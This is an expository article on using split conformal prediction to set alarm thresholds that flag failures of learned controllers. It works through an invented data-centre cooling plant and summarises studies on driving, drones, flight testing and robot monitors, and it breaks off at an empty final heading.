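# Conformal prediction for flagging failures of learned controllers

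## How split conformal prediction turns a score into a failure flag

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching an error rate to a model's output without knowing whether the model is accurate. It compares a new case with past cases and assumes only that every ordering of them is equally likely. Statisticians developed it to put margins of error around predictions. Engineers who work on robots and other automated machinery have since used it for the narrower task of deciding when to raise an alarm.

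A failure flag is a yes-or-no signal that should warn of a learned controller's failure early enough for something safer to take over. A learned controller is a control policy that engineers train from data rather than derive from a verified model of the system. Much of industry conventionally uses proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers instead. A PID controller adjusts a fan or a valve according to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. A technician can read its three settings and guess fairly well what it will do. A neural network that turns a hundred sensor readings into twenty commands has no comparable settings that would let a technician predict its behavior.

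### A learned controller in a working data centre

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used such a network to control the cooling of two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely on records of past operation, using a reward that scores each recorded step, so operators don't have to try out a half-trained policy on live servers. The records covered 20 months in one room and 15 in the other, at five-minute intervals. The reward penalised fan power and open water valves, but also warm air. Once deployed, the policy read the sensors every five minutes and set the fan speed and valve opening of up to 11 air-cooling units.

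It ran for more than 2000 hours during 2024. The cooling units used 14 to 21% less energy per unit of server energy than under the PID controllers, and the air in the cold aisles (the corridors from which servers draw cooling air) never passed the 25°C limit. Uptime Institute warns in *AI cooling optimization* (2026), a briefing for data-centre operators, that reported figures of this kind are not always comparable and may be little help in predicting savings at another site.

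The clean safety record warrants similar caution. Two thousand hours is about 83 days. If those days were independent, a controller that overheated a room once every two months would still have had roughly a one-in-four chance of getting through them without an incident. At 95% confidence, the record rules out only daily failure rates above about 3.5%. The experiment is unusually long for its kind, but this uncertainty explains why an operator might want an alarm as well as a track record.

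Writing the alarm's rules by hand is hard. Zhan and colleagues point out that server loads shift constantly and produce complicated temperature fields, and that simulators of a server room are expensive and still differ from the real thing. The historical data are also narrow because the old controllers generated them, so they contain little about the states a new policy might reach. On a small test bed with 22 servers, two other learned methods saved energy but overheated the cold aisle. The engineers also expect to retrain their own policy every few months as the building changes, which would make any list of its known faults out of date.

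In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) summarise the limits of older fault-detection methods. Redundant hardware requires extra components, signal processing works well only on processes in a steady state, and plausibility checks miss any fault that leaves the readings physically plausible. Model-based detection needs a very accurate model of the system, and with such a model there would be less need for a learned controller. They conclude that nobody can guarantee the safety of these systems from first principles, so any guarantee has to rely on data.

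### An invented cooling plant

The running example is an invented plant, simpler than the real one. Ten air-cooling units cool one server hall, and a learned controller sets their fans and valves every five minutes, 288 times a day. A run is one day of operation, midnight to midnight. It counts as a failure if any cold-aisle sensor reads above 25°C while the learned controller is in charge.

When a failure is flagged, a fallback takes over until midnight. It is a set of conventional PID controllers with cautious settings, which keep the hall cold but use more electricity. A false alarm therefore wastes some energy, but the servers get hot if a failure goes unflagged.

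The flag needs a nonconformity score, a number computed while the plant runs that measures how unusual or dangerous the situation looks. In the invented plant, a separate model forecasts every cold-aisle temperature five minutes ahead, and the software compares each forecast with the reading that follows. The day's score is the largest gap since midnight, in degrees. This score is meant to catch a sticking valve or a badly judged command early, on the assumption that either will make temperatures depart from the forecast before the hall gets too hot. The guarantee below holds even if that assumption is wrong.

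The remaining step is to pick the threshold, the score at which the flag goes up. Conformal prediction sets it using calibration data, past cases that played no part in training, instead of an engineer's guess, such as 2°C. The forecaster's errors on its training data would give a threshold that is too low, because models fit their training data too closely and those errors run small. The flag would then go up far too often. The invented plant has 199 calibration cases, all days on which the learned controller ran and nothing overheated.

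### Exchangeability, and how it differs from independence

We can use past scores to judge tomorrow's only if tomorrow resembles the past in some way. Split conformal prediction requires the scores to be exchangeable, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same under every permutation. If the dates were removed from the 200 scores, nobody could tell from the scores which one came from the new day.

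This is easy to confuse with independence, and neither implies the other.

- Put one red and one blue ball in an urn and draw both. Red-then-blue and blue-then-red each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. They are as dependent as two draws can be, since the first settles the second.
- Toss a fair coin, then a loaded one that lands heads nine times in ten. The tosses are independent. But heads-then-tails has probability 0.05 and tails-then-heads has 0.45, so order matters and the tosses are not exchangeable.

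Independent and identically distributed data, the usual assumption in machine learning, are always exchangeable. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption, but still a restrictive one. The elements must share one distribution, and any dependence among them must be unaffected by their order. Consecutive readings from a physical system are rarely exchangeable, because readings close in time tend to be similar. The temperature at 14:05, for example, resembles the one at 14:00 far more than the one at 03:00.

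Practitioners can get closer to exchangeability by choosing what counts as one case. Luo and colleagues tested a collision warning on recorded driving scenes about 20 seconds long. Trajectories within a scene are correlated, so they drew one at random from each scene and treated the scenes as exchangeable. Taking one score per day similarly reduces the correlation between cases in the invented plant. It does not correct for a heatwave that lasts a week or a hall that gains forty new servers in March. In such cases the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how much has changed.

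### The procedure

Conformal prediction usually returns a set of plausible answers, such as every diagnosis compatible with a scan, that contains the true answer with a chosen probability. A flag needs only the threshold used to build that set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents this variant as outlier detection, with calibration on clean data. Let n be the number of calibration cases and α (alpha) the error level, which is the share of ordinary cases the operator will accept having flagged.

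1. Fix the score using training data only. After this step neither the forecaster nor the formula for the score may change.
2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration cases and sort the results from smallest to largest.
3. Compute k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounding up to a whole number. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score. If k comes out larger than n, the threshold is infinite and the flag never goes up.
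4. In operation, compute the score of the new case and raise the flag if it exceeds the threshold.

"Split" means that steps 1 and 2 use separate data. None of the steps needs heavy computation, and the neural network doesn't need retraining when α changes.

With 199 failure-free days and an error level of 5%, k is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score. If this score is 1.8°C in the invented plant, the PID controllers take over as soon as any cold-aisle reading differs from its forecast by more than 1.8°C.

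### Why the bound holds

For the proof, we pool the n calibration scores with the score from the new case and assume for now that no two of these n + 1 scores are equal.

Exchangeability makes each of the (n + 1)! possible orderings of these scores equally likely. The new score holds any given rank in n! of them, so each rank has probability n!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1). At the invented plant, a new day's score is as likely to be the 3rd smallest of the 200 as the 120th smallest or the largest.

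The new score stays at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is k or lower. To see this, note that a score no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score has at most k − 1 calibration scores beneath it. Adding up k ranks of probability 1/(n + 1) each gives

P(no flag on an ordinary case) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where the inequality holds because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. This probability is the coverage: the chance that the new case falls on the promised side of the threshold. Rounding up adds less than one to k, so coverage also stays below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The flag is thus neither too trigger-happy nor much too reluctant, at least by this measure.

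Real thermometers report temperature in steps of about a tenth of a degree, so scores can tie. The lower bound still holds with ties, but the flag may go up a little less often than α allows. Adding a tiny random number to every score breaks the ties and restores the upper bound.

At the invented plant, the false alarm rate is exactly 5%. Nine of the 199 calibration scores lie above the threshold, so a new score exceeds it by ranking anywhere from 191 to 200 among all 200 scores, which has a probability of 10/200. If conditions don't change, the operators should expect about 18 needless handovers to the PID controllers over a year of ordinary days. Whether that is tolerable depends on how the handovers affect the electricity bill.

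The "+ 1" in the formula keeps coverage from falling below the 95% target. At n = 199 it makes no difference. With 200 calibration days, the uncorrected 95% quantile is still the 190th smallest score, which gives coverage of 190/201, or 94.5%. The corrected formula uses the 191st and gives 95.02%. The difference is larger with 20 calibration days, where the uncorrected threshold covers 90.5% and the corrected one 95.2%.

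The same formula gives the minimum amount of calibration data. The threshold is finite once n reaches 1/α − 1, which is 19 days for a 5% error level, 99 days for 1%, and 999 days, nearly three years, for 0.1%. At that minimum, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so one unusual day can determine it.

The flag can also be based on a conformal p-value, which Angelopoulos and colleagues define as the number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one, plus one, all divided by n + 1. If three of the 199 calibration days had scores at least as high as today's, the p-value is 4/200, or 2%. Raising the flag whenever the p-value is at or below α gives the same decisions as the threshold, and the operator can also see how unusual the score is.

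The 5% is a bound on the false alarm rate, the share of failure-free days that set off the flag, because the calibration days were all failure-free. A bound on missed failures requires calibration data from failures. The 5% bound also applies to the average over all the calibration sets and new days that might have occurred, so the rate for these particular 199 calibration days may be somewhat higher or lower.

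### What "distribution-free" buys

The conformal bound is distribution-free, which means it holds for any distribution of the data and at any sample size, because the proof uses only the ranks of the scores. The textbook alternative assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and sets the threshold at the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. If that assumption is right, 5% of ordinary days exceed the threshold. If the scores instead follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, 7.1% do, and collecting more data will not correct the error. The conformal threshold gives 5% in both cases.

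The guarantee also holds for any score, including a useless one. Suppose somebody at the invented plant replaces the forecast error with a new random number between 0 and 1 each day. The 199 calibration numbers and the new one are exchangeable, so the procedure still flags 5% of ordinary days. But the random number has no connection with the hall, so the procedure also flags only 5% of the days on which the hall is about to overheat, and misses the other 95%.

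Luo and colleagues ran a similar experiment but calibrated on failures, so their bound applied to the miss rate (the share of real failures that occur without a flag) instead of the false alarm rate. The task was to warn when a robot arm would fail to pick up an object, and the score was a neural network's estimate of the chance of success. At an error level of 5%, the alarm missed 5% of failures and went off on 11% of successful grasps. They then mixed random noise into the score, making it a quarter noise, then half, then all noise. The miss rate stayed within its bound throughout. The false alarm rate rose with every step and ended between 90 and 95%, because an alarm that goes off at random has to go off 95% of the time to catch 95% of failures.

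So calibration sets the false alarm rate, and the quality of the score determines how many failures the flag misses. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example from a different field, using a middling score. They calibrated a detector of toxic online comments on harmless ones, at an error level of 10%, and it caught 70% of the toxic comments. A theorem guarantees the 10% limit on false alarms, but the 70% had to be measured, and it describes only one language model on one dataset. The detection rate is arguably what matters most for a failure flag, and engineers can get it only by building a good score and testing it on failures.

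### Where the method came from

Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published the first form of conformal prediction in 1998, and a version built on p-values followed in 1999. The underlying ideas are older. Statisticians in the 1940s used ranks to build "tolerance regions" that capture a stated share of future observations. Angelopoulos and Bates trace the nonconformity score to work by Andrey Kolmogorov, Vovk's teacher, on what makes a finite sequence look random.

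The early method, now called full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both training and calibration, but it must refit the model for every candidate answer, which is infeasible for a large neural network. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version in 2002. It fits the model only once but sets aside some of the data for calibration. *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, a 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer, collects the theory.

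Roboticists began using conformal prediction about fifteen years later. The earliest robotics and control applications that Luo and colleagues cite date from 2020. One predicted the future paths of moving agents for a motion planner, and the other checked for unfamiliar inputs in machines with learned components. Their 2021 paper presented a general way to build warning systems with the method. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a robot that learns from occasional human labels which situations are unsafe, raises a warning calibrated to catch a chosen fraction of its policy's future errors, and switches to a backup safety mode when the warning comes.

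## Bounding missed failures and bounding false alarms

The 5% bound in the invented cooling plant limits needless handovers to the PID controllers, but it does not limit overheating. If a software fault made the score read zero every day, the flag would never go up. The false alarm rate would then be 0%, which is within the bound, but every failure would be missed.

To bound missed failures, operators can run the same procedure with past failures as the calibration cases. The ranking argument then applies to the next failure instead of the next ordinary day, and the error level becomes a limit on the miss rate. This bound also has a useless solution, which is to keep the flag up all the time. In either case the theorem bounds only one kind of error, so operators have to measure the other. Failures should be rarer than ordinary days, so operators will usually have fewer calibration cases for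 bounding misses.

### Calibrating on failures

Luo and colleagues set out the failure version in full. Their warning system uses a model to predict what will happen next, such as the paths of nearby cars. A safety score f measures the actual outcome, for example the distance to the nearest car, and the outcome is unsafe if f falls below a limit f₀. The system can't measure f in time to warn, so it computes a surrogate score g from the prediction. Low values of f and g mean danger, whereas in the cooling plant high values did.

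The requirement is

P(warning | f < f₀) ≥ 1 − ε,

so that of all the situations that turn out unsafe, at most a share ε (epsilon) arrive without a warning. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Keep only the recorded cases that turned out unsafe, and compute the surrogate score of each. Let M be their number.
2. When a new situation arrives, compute its surrogate score and count the recorded failures that scored lower. If some scored exactly the same, add a random whole number between zero and the number of ties.
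3. Add one to the count and divide by M + 1. Call the result q.
4. Warn if q is at most 1 − ε.

The system therefore stays silent only when the new situation looks safer than nearly all the recorded failures did. Statisticians call this class-conditional or Mondrian conformal prediction. It gives each category of cases its own guarantee, and the relevant category here is "unsafe".

If the new situation is a failure, and exchangeable with the recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to M + 1 among them. The system misses it when the rank exceeds (1 − ε)(M + 1), which gives

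miss rate ≤ ε + 1/(M + 1).

The extra 1/(M + 1) arises because the algorithm rounds (1 − ε)(M + 1) down to a whole rank, which can leave it one rank too low. Rounding up, as the standard split procedure does, removes the extra term but produces a few more warnings. Luo and colleagues keep rounding down and set ε to the target minus 1/(M + 1).

In the invented plant, this can change the threshold a lot. Suppose the plant had 39 recorded overheating days and a 5% target. Since 40 × 0.95 = 38, the flag must go up whenever the score reaches the 38th largest of the 39 failure scores, which is the second smallest. Suppose also that most failures followed a forecast error above 3°C, but two followed errors of only 0.7°C and 0.9°C. The threshold is then 0.9°C, half the 1.8°C that came from calibrating on ordinary days. If a third of ordinary days also reach 0.9°C, the PID controllers will run the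 hall on about a third of all days. The miss-rate bound permits that because the threshold is set by the failures with the lowest scores, regardless of how many ordinary days it flags.

Because calibration leaves out safe examples, the share of failures in the data does not affect the bound, and engineers can deliberately collect far more failures than normal operation would produce. Luo and colleagues checked this by deleting safe examples from a set of driving data, and the results did not change qualitatively. The recorded failures must still be of the same sort as future ones.

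### How many failures the bound needs

The minimum of 1/ε − 1 calibration cases now applies to failures alone, so a 5% miss rate requires about 19 failures and a 1% miss rate about 99. With fewer, the algorithm can meet the target only by warning every time. Luo and colleagues recommend using somewhat more than the minimum to keep false alarms down, such as about 30 failures for a 5% target.

They also prove that no cleverer use of the ranks gets around this. Failures land on each of the M + 1 ranks equally often, so a rule that stays silent at even one rank misses a failure with probability 1/(M + 1). To push the miss rate lower than that, the rule must sometimes warn at random, whatever the rank. It follows that

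false alarm rate ≥ 1 − (M + 1)ε.

With four recorded failures and a target of missing at most 1% of failures, the flag must go up on at least 95% of ordinary days. This minimum falls to 50% with 49 recorded failures and to zero with 99. The proof covers rules that depend only on the order of the scores, and Luo and colleagues conjecture that the bound holds for every rule.

Well-run infrastructure can take a long time to record 99 failures. If the invented plant overheats on one day in 200, it needs about 54 years to record that many, and more than ten years to record the 19 needed for a 5% target. Retraining the controller would arguably mean starting the count again, since a new policy may fail in new ways. The real cooling system that Zhan and colleagues ran for more than 2000 hours recorded no failures, so it provided none to calibrate on.

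Luo and colleagues nevertheless present their method as frugal, and compare it with the usual approach in statistical learning theory. There, an engineer fixes a threshold, counts its misses on M independent failures, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far the true miss rate can lie above the observed one. To certify a miss rate of ε with confidence 1 − δ, even when the test shows no misses, this takes at least

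M ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

failures. At 95% confidence that is 600 failures for a 5% miss rate, against 19.

The comparison makes the conformal method look better than it should, because Hoeffding's inequality is loose when errors are rare. If the true miss rate were ε, the chance of catching all M failures would be (1 − ε)^M. Once that chance falls below δ, a test with no misses shows with confidence 1 − δ that the miss rate is below ε. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) uses the same condition to set its minimum sample size, which is 59 failures for a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence.

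| Target miss rate | Conformal bound | Exact test with no misses, 95% confidence | Hoeffding's inequality, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 150 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 14,979 |

The actual reduction is therefore a factor of about three, and both numbers grow in proportion to 1/ε. The 59 failures can be used to choose the threshold as well as check it. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), which controls the miss rate of camera-based fire alarms, describes an earlier procedure of this kind, the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm. It sets the threshold at one of the ranked failure scores, chosen so that the miss rate stays below the target with high probability.

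The larger sample gives a stronger guarantee, one that applies to the particular threshold in use. The conformal bound holds only on average over all the calibration sets that could have been collected, but it requires only that each new failure be exchangeable with the recorded ones. Future failures may depend on one another, though the misses may then come in clusters.

### The bound in driving and grasping

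Luo and colleagues tested their driver warning on two public sets of recorded traffic, using an off-the-shelf model to predict where other road users would go. The safety score was a distance that treats a car straight ahead as closer than one alongside. They calibrated the warning on 50 to 70 unsafe cases from nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. Over 100 random splits of the data, the miss rate stayed within its bound and within one or two percentage points of the target, and the false alarm rate was well below 1%. Results were similar on the second dataset, from Lyft, with about 50 unsafe cases.

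"Unsafe" here meant that another road user came too close, even if there was no collision. That explains how nuScenes could supply so many cases from a validation split of only 105 scenes. Operators who have too few failures could also use a broader definition. Those at the invented plant could count any day above 24°C as a failure and collect cases much faster. But the bound would then apply to days above 24°C as a group, and the flag might still miss the few that pass 25°C.

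The results also varied substantially between splits, which the averages don't show. At a 6% target on the Lyft data, the variance of the miss rate was 0.0014, which Luo and colleagues call very low. That is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so a split with 10% misses would not have been unusual. Some of this variation is noise from small test sets.

In the grasping experiment, lowering the target miss rate from 10% to 5% raised the false alarm rate from 4% to 11%. The measured miss rate matched the target both times. For a given score, the operator can reduce one error rate only by increasing the other.

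### Failures that people label

A formula or a recorded outcome defined failure in the driving and grasping tests, but some failures are easier to recognise than to define. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, a person watches simulated flights of a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, and stops each one when it starts to look unsafe. The software stores the drone's state at that moment. In later flights, it compares the current state with the nearest stored unsafe state and the nearest safe one, and raises a warning when the unsafe state is close enough relative to the safe one.

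Split conformal prediction would set aside some of the unsafe flights for calibration, but there are only 25 of them. The quadcopter method calibrates on all 25. It scores each unsafe state against the other 24, as if it were new, and sets the threshold from the 25 scores. The miss-rate bound provably holds even though the data are used twice. With 25 failures for calibration, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%. A random forest, a standard classifier used for comparison in the same experiments, needed 10 failures set aside for calibration, so the lowest miss rate it could guarantee was 1/11, or 9.1%. Its warnings were otherwise about as good as the quadcopter method's.

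The drone's controller had no information about where the obstacles were and crashed in 52% of the demonstration flights. The warning system used data from 25 unsafe flights and a 20% target. None of the 50 test flights with the system ended in a collision, but the warning had to go off often because the controller was so bad. Over 20 repetitions with new data and 500 test flights, the rate of crashes without a warning stayed within its limit. A harder test used a neural network that flew a drone through a gate from camera images. One annotator stopped 45 of 200 simulated flights, and 30 of those were enough to keep the average miss rate below the target with each of four ways of compressing the images. The choice of compression mainly affected the false alarms.

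A warning at the moment of failure is of little use, however, so Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, count a late warning as a miss. Test pilots fly abrupt manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain, and need to know when to break off. The monitor has to warn them at least a quarter of a second before the sideways acceleration reaches half the acceleration of gravity. For each failed flight, the calibration data therefore contain the readings from a quarter of a second before the failure. The monitor uses a linear model to predict from the last three readings where the aircraft will be a quarter of a second later, then evaluates the prediction with the nearest-neighbour comparison from the quadcopter work.

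The failures came from a simulator that drew the aircraft's parameters at random until 50 flights had failed. With ten such datasets and 500 test flights, the average miss rate stayed below the target. Feldman and colleagues' monitor beat all but one of the four alternatives they tried. The exception was a very simple one that used the predicted sideways acceleration itself as the score. That approach works only where engineers can specify the failure limit, as they can in the invented plant. A forecast of the cold-aisle temperature might well be a better score there than the error of the forecast.

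### Flags that engineers calibrate on successes

Most monitors for robots bound false alarms instead. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) is typical. It uses 19 successful runs for each surgical task, and at a 5% error level the threshold is the highest score among them. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also fits its thresholds without any failures, for a robot with two arms. Engineers can collect the data in an afternoon without making the robot fail. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) points out that a monitor that gets no feedback on which of its alarms were right can enforce only a false-alarm guarantee while it runs.

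*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves a bound on false alarms for its monitor. It warns that this bound does not guarantee that the monitor will detect failures, and that such a guarantee would require failure data or assumptions about the distribution.

A bound on false alarms guarantees little about how many failures a monitor will catch. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu et al., 2026) gives an example with language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, such as booking something on a website. It trains a neural network to read the steps so far and estimate the risk that the run will soon fail, and sets the alarm threshold on successful runs. With the same false alarm budget of 10%, the monitor caught on average 56% of failures in web-browsing tasks and 93% in customer-service tasks.

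For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained 48 versions of a simpler monitor, a finite-state machine with a risk value for each state and a maximum size that ranged from 8 to 64 states. At the 10% false alarm budget, 25 of the 48 raised no alert on any test run, including all 12 trained on web browsing. These 25 met the bound with a false alarm rate of 0%, but they detected no failures.

The cause was a score with too few distinct values. Huang and colleagues traced the problem in a second kind of finite-state monitor, which also never raised an alarm on web browsing. With 136 successful calibration runs, a 10% budget allows at most 12 to score above the threshold. But in each trained monitor, between 15 and 62 of those runs had passed through the state with the highest risk value, so the threshold had to sit above any value the monitor could produce. The monitors were still fairly good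 at telling risky moments from safe ones, keeping at least 90% of the neural network's performance on the usual measure of ranking quality. An operator who reused an existing four-level alarm panel as the score for a cooling plant could also end up with a flag that never fires, and the certificate would still look fine.

A high detection rate can also be misleading if the alerts come late. One of the older methods in the same comparison caught every failure on three of the four sets of tasks, with roughly the same limit on false alarms, but its first alert came, on average, when only 4 to 8% of the run remained.

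Some systems can guarantee a limit on either missed failures or false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tunes one monitor for language-model output first to limit false alarms and then to limit missed detections. A strict limit on missed detections leads to frequent false alarms, especially for the model that makes fewer mistakes.

Engineers can limit both missed failures and false alarms if they have recorded failures and successes. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. It counts the calibration failures that got no alarm in time and the calibration successes that got one, then uses exact binomial tests to check both counts against their limits. If the score separates failures from successes poorly, no threshold passes both tests.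 *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* also needs recorded failures, but it leaves doubtful cases undecided so that both error limits apply to the cases it does decide.

### How many flags are real

Suppose the invented plant achieves both, with a flag that catches 95% of failures and goes up on 5% of ordinary days. Failures happen on one day in 200, so 4000 days include 20 failures and 3980 ordinary days. The flag catches 19 of the failures and goes up on 199 of the ordinary days. About 9% (19) of the 218 flags mark real failures.

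The same calculation as a formula, with failure rate p, miss rate m and false alarm rate a, is

share of real flags = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a].

Because p is small, the share of flags that are real depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Catching every failure would raise that share only from 8.7% to 9.1%. To make half the flags real, the operator would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.5%. Setting a threshold at this level takes only about 209 ordinary days of data. But a higher threshold misses more failures, and data from ordinary days can't bound how many.

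Test results can hide this problem. The evaluation of the surgical robot monitor used 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. In that mixture, if a monitor flagged 95% of failed runs and 5% of successful ones, about 99% of its flags would be correct. Including extra failures in the data doesn't invalidate the miss-rate bound, but it makes the share of correct flags meaningless as an estimate for normal operation.

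Whether 9% is bad depends on what happens after a flag. If the PID controllers take over automatically and the only loss is some electricity, ten needless handovers for each real one may be acceptable. If a technician has to drive out each time, the technician will probably stop hurrying, and the 95% will no longer apply to the system as a whole.

Rare failures also help the operator, because a higher miss rate can be acceptable when there are few failures to miss. The quadcopter work notes that the chance of an unflagged failure in any given run is the miss rate times the failure rate. If the invented plant fails on 1 day in 200 and the detector misses 5% of failures, an unflagged failure occurs on average once every 4000 days, or about 11 years. An operator who accepts that doesn't need a 1% miss rate, and so needs only 19 failures for calibration instead of 99.

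### Whether simulators can supply the failures

When failures are scarce, they can be simulated, as they were for both the quadcopter and the flight-test monitors. A simulator can produce 99 crashes overnight without hurting anyone. The proof still applies because it does not depend on where the failures came from.

The guarantee requires the next real failure to be exchangeable with the simulated ones. The simulated tests of both monitors could not check this, because the test flights came from the same simulators as the calibration flights.

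The assumption can fail badly when a network is calibrated on synthetic images and then used on real ones. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) trained a neural network on synthetic images to estimate a satellite's position and orientation. It then used split conformal prediction, with 1000 more synthetic images, to put a region around each estimate that should contain the true orientation 90% of the time. On two sets of real images, the regions for one version of the network contained the true orientation 9 to 13% and 21 to 27% of the time. Reaching 90% on the worse set would have required regions that covered about 78% of all possible orientations. The equivalent failure flag would raise an alarm most of the time.

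Better simulation helps preserve coverage. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) uses unlabelled real images to make synthetic ones look more realistic before calibration. This restored coverage in its experiments but does not guarantee it. Any remaining loss of coverage depends on how much the scores of the converted images differ from those of real ones, and measuring that difference requires labelled real images. A plant operator has the same problem, because confirming that simulated overheating resembles real overheating requires records of the real thing.

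A simulator can also leave out a whole kind of failure. The quadcopter experiments tested this with a target miss rate of 5% and 25 recorded crashes. When all of the recorded flights began on one side of the room, the miss rate rose sharply as more of the later flights began on the other side, where the drone hit different pillars. The miss rate stayed near 5% when a quarter of the recorded flights began on that other side, regardless of how many later flights began there. So a simulator should include every kind of failure, but it need not get their frequencies right. For a server hall, somebody would have to think of sticking valves, blocked filters and mislabelled sensors in advance, and simulators of server rooms are expensive and imperfect even for normal operation.

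Simulated failures therefore seem useful for building a score and choosing a first threshold, but they are a poor basis for quoting a miss rate to the owner of the servers. A handful of real failures can at least expose a bad simulator. If the true miss rate were 5% and failures were independent, the flag would miss two or more of the first three real failures less than 1% of the time. An operator who sees this should stop trusting the simulated figure. Catching all three would be only weak evidence for that figure, since a flag with a 30% miss rate would do so about a third of the time.

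## What an average guarantee leaves open

A guaranteed miss rate is an average, even when the flag is calibrated on many real failures. If the invented cooling plant calibrates its flag on past overheating days with a target miss rate of 5%, the bound averages over every set of failures the plant might have recorded and every failure that might come next. But the operators have only one set of records, and the next failure will happen in particular weather at a particular server load.

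The same 5% can appear in three different statements. Let D be the calibration data and X the current situation, such as the outdoor temperature, the server load and the time of day.

- The marginal guarantee is P(flag | failure) ≥ 95%, where chance enters through both the calibration data and the new failure.
- A calibration-conditional guarantee is P(flag | failure, D) ≥ 95%. It concerns the threshold actually in use. If the operators kept that threshold for a very long time, this is the share of failures they would see flagged.
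- A situation-conditional guarantee is P(flag | failure, X = x) ≥ 95% for every x, so it holds in a heat wave as well as on a mild night.

In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) sorted guarantees into eight types by what they hold fixed. Split conformal prediction gives the marginal guarantee whenever the data are exchangeable. It comes close to the calibration-conditional guarantee if the data are also independent and plentiful. No useful method gives the situation-conditional guarantee for every distribution.

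### The luck of the calibration set

Suppose the plant has 19 recorded failures, the fewest that a 5% target allows. The method then raises a flag whenever the score reaches the lowest of the 19 failure scores, and the true miss rate is the share of future failures that score below that threshold.

The true miss rate exceeds 10% exactly when all 19 recorded failures scored above the 10th percentile of all failure scores. If failures are independent, the probability of this is 0.9^19, or 13.5%. So about one in seven plants that follow the procedure correctly would end up with a flag that misses more than twice the intended share of failures.

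Angelopoulos and colleagues give the general result. If the scores are independent draws from one distribution and never tie, the coverage of the threshold in use follows a Beta distribution,

coverage given D ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k),

where n is the number of calibration cases and k the rank that sets the threshold. This Beta distribution describes where the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 tends to fall. It applies to any score because the procedure uses only ranks, so we can replace the scores with uniform random numbers without changing anything. When (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, the mean is 1 − α and the variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For a 5% target miss rate, this gives:

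| Recorded failures | Standard deviation of the true miss rate | Chance that it exceeds 5% | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.8 points | 38% | 13.5% |
| 39 | 3.4 points | 41% | 8.8% |
| 99 | 2.2 points | 44% | 2.5% |
| 199 | 1.5 points | 46% | 0.4% |

More data makes a large excess over 5% unlikely, but the chance of exceeding 5% at all rises towards one half, because the average stays at 5% and the distribution becomes more symmetric around it.

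The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. A threshold set from 199 ordinary days gives about 18 needless handovers a year on average, but one that is a standard deviation off in either direction would give about 13 or 24.

An operator who wants a bound on the threshold in use can run the same procedure at a stricter error level α′. For a bound of α with confidence 1 − δ, Angelopoulos and colleagues choose α′ to satisfy

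F(1 − α) = δ,

where F is the cumulative distribution function of Beta((1 − α′)(n + 1), α′(n + 1)). F(1 − α) is the chance of drawing a calibration set that gives too little coverage. In practice the threshold has to sit at a whole rank, so the operator takes the lowest rank at which this chance is no more than δ.

With 199 ordinary days, limiting the false alarm rate to 5% with 95% confidence requires raising the threshold from the 190th smallest score to the 195th, which corresponds to an α′ of 2.5%. This reduces the chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds 5% from 46% to 2.7%. But the higher threshold will probably miss more failures. Limiting the miss rate to 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 failures, the same number as in the exact test described earlier. With only 19, the flag would have to go up at least some of the time regardless of the score.

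This correction needs data that are independent, not just exchangeable. Suppose an urn holds balls numbered 1 to 20, and all are drawn at random, with the first 19 as calibration cases and the last as the new case. Every order is equally likely, so the last ball has a 5% chance of being the highest and the marginal bound holds exactly. But the first 19 balls determine the last one, so coverage given the calibration set is either 100% or zero. A plant whose 19 failures all came from one faulty batch of valves has a milder version of this problem, because those failures carry less information than 19 unrelated ones.

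Vovk showed that the split method has this kind of validity without modification. Full conformal prediction, which uses the same data for training and calibration, has no such general guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a contrived score for which the full method's realised coverage is zero with probability close to α. The quadcopter monitor also uses its 25 unsafe flights twice, so the Beta calculation does not automatically apply to it.

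### Why no flag can guarantee every situation

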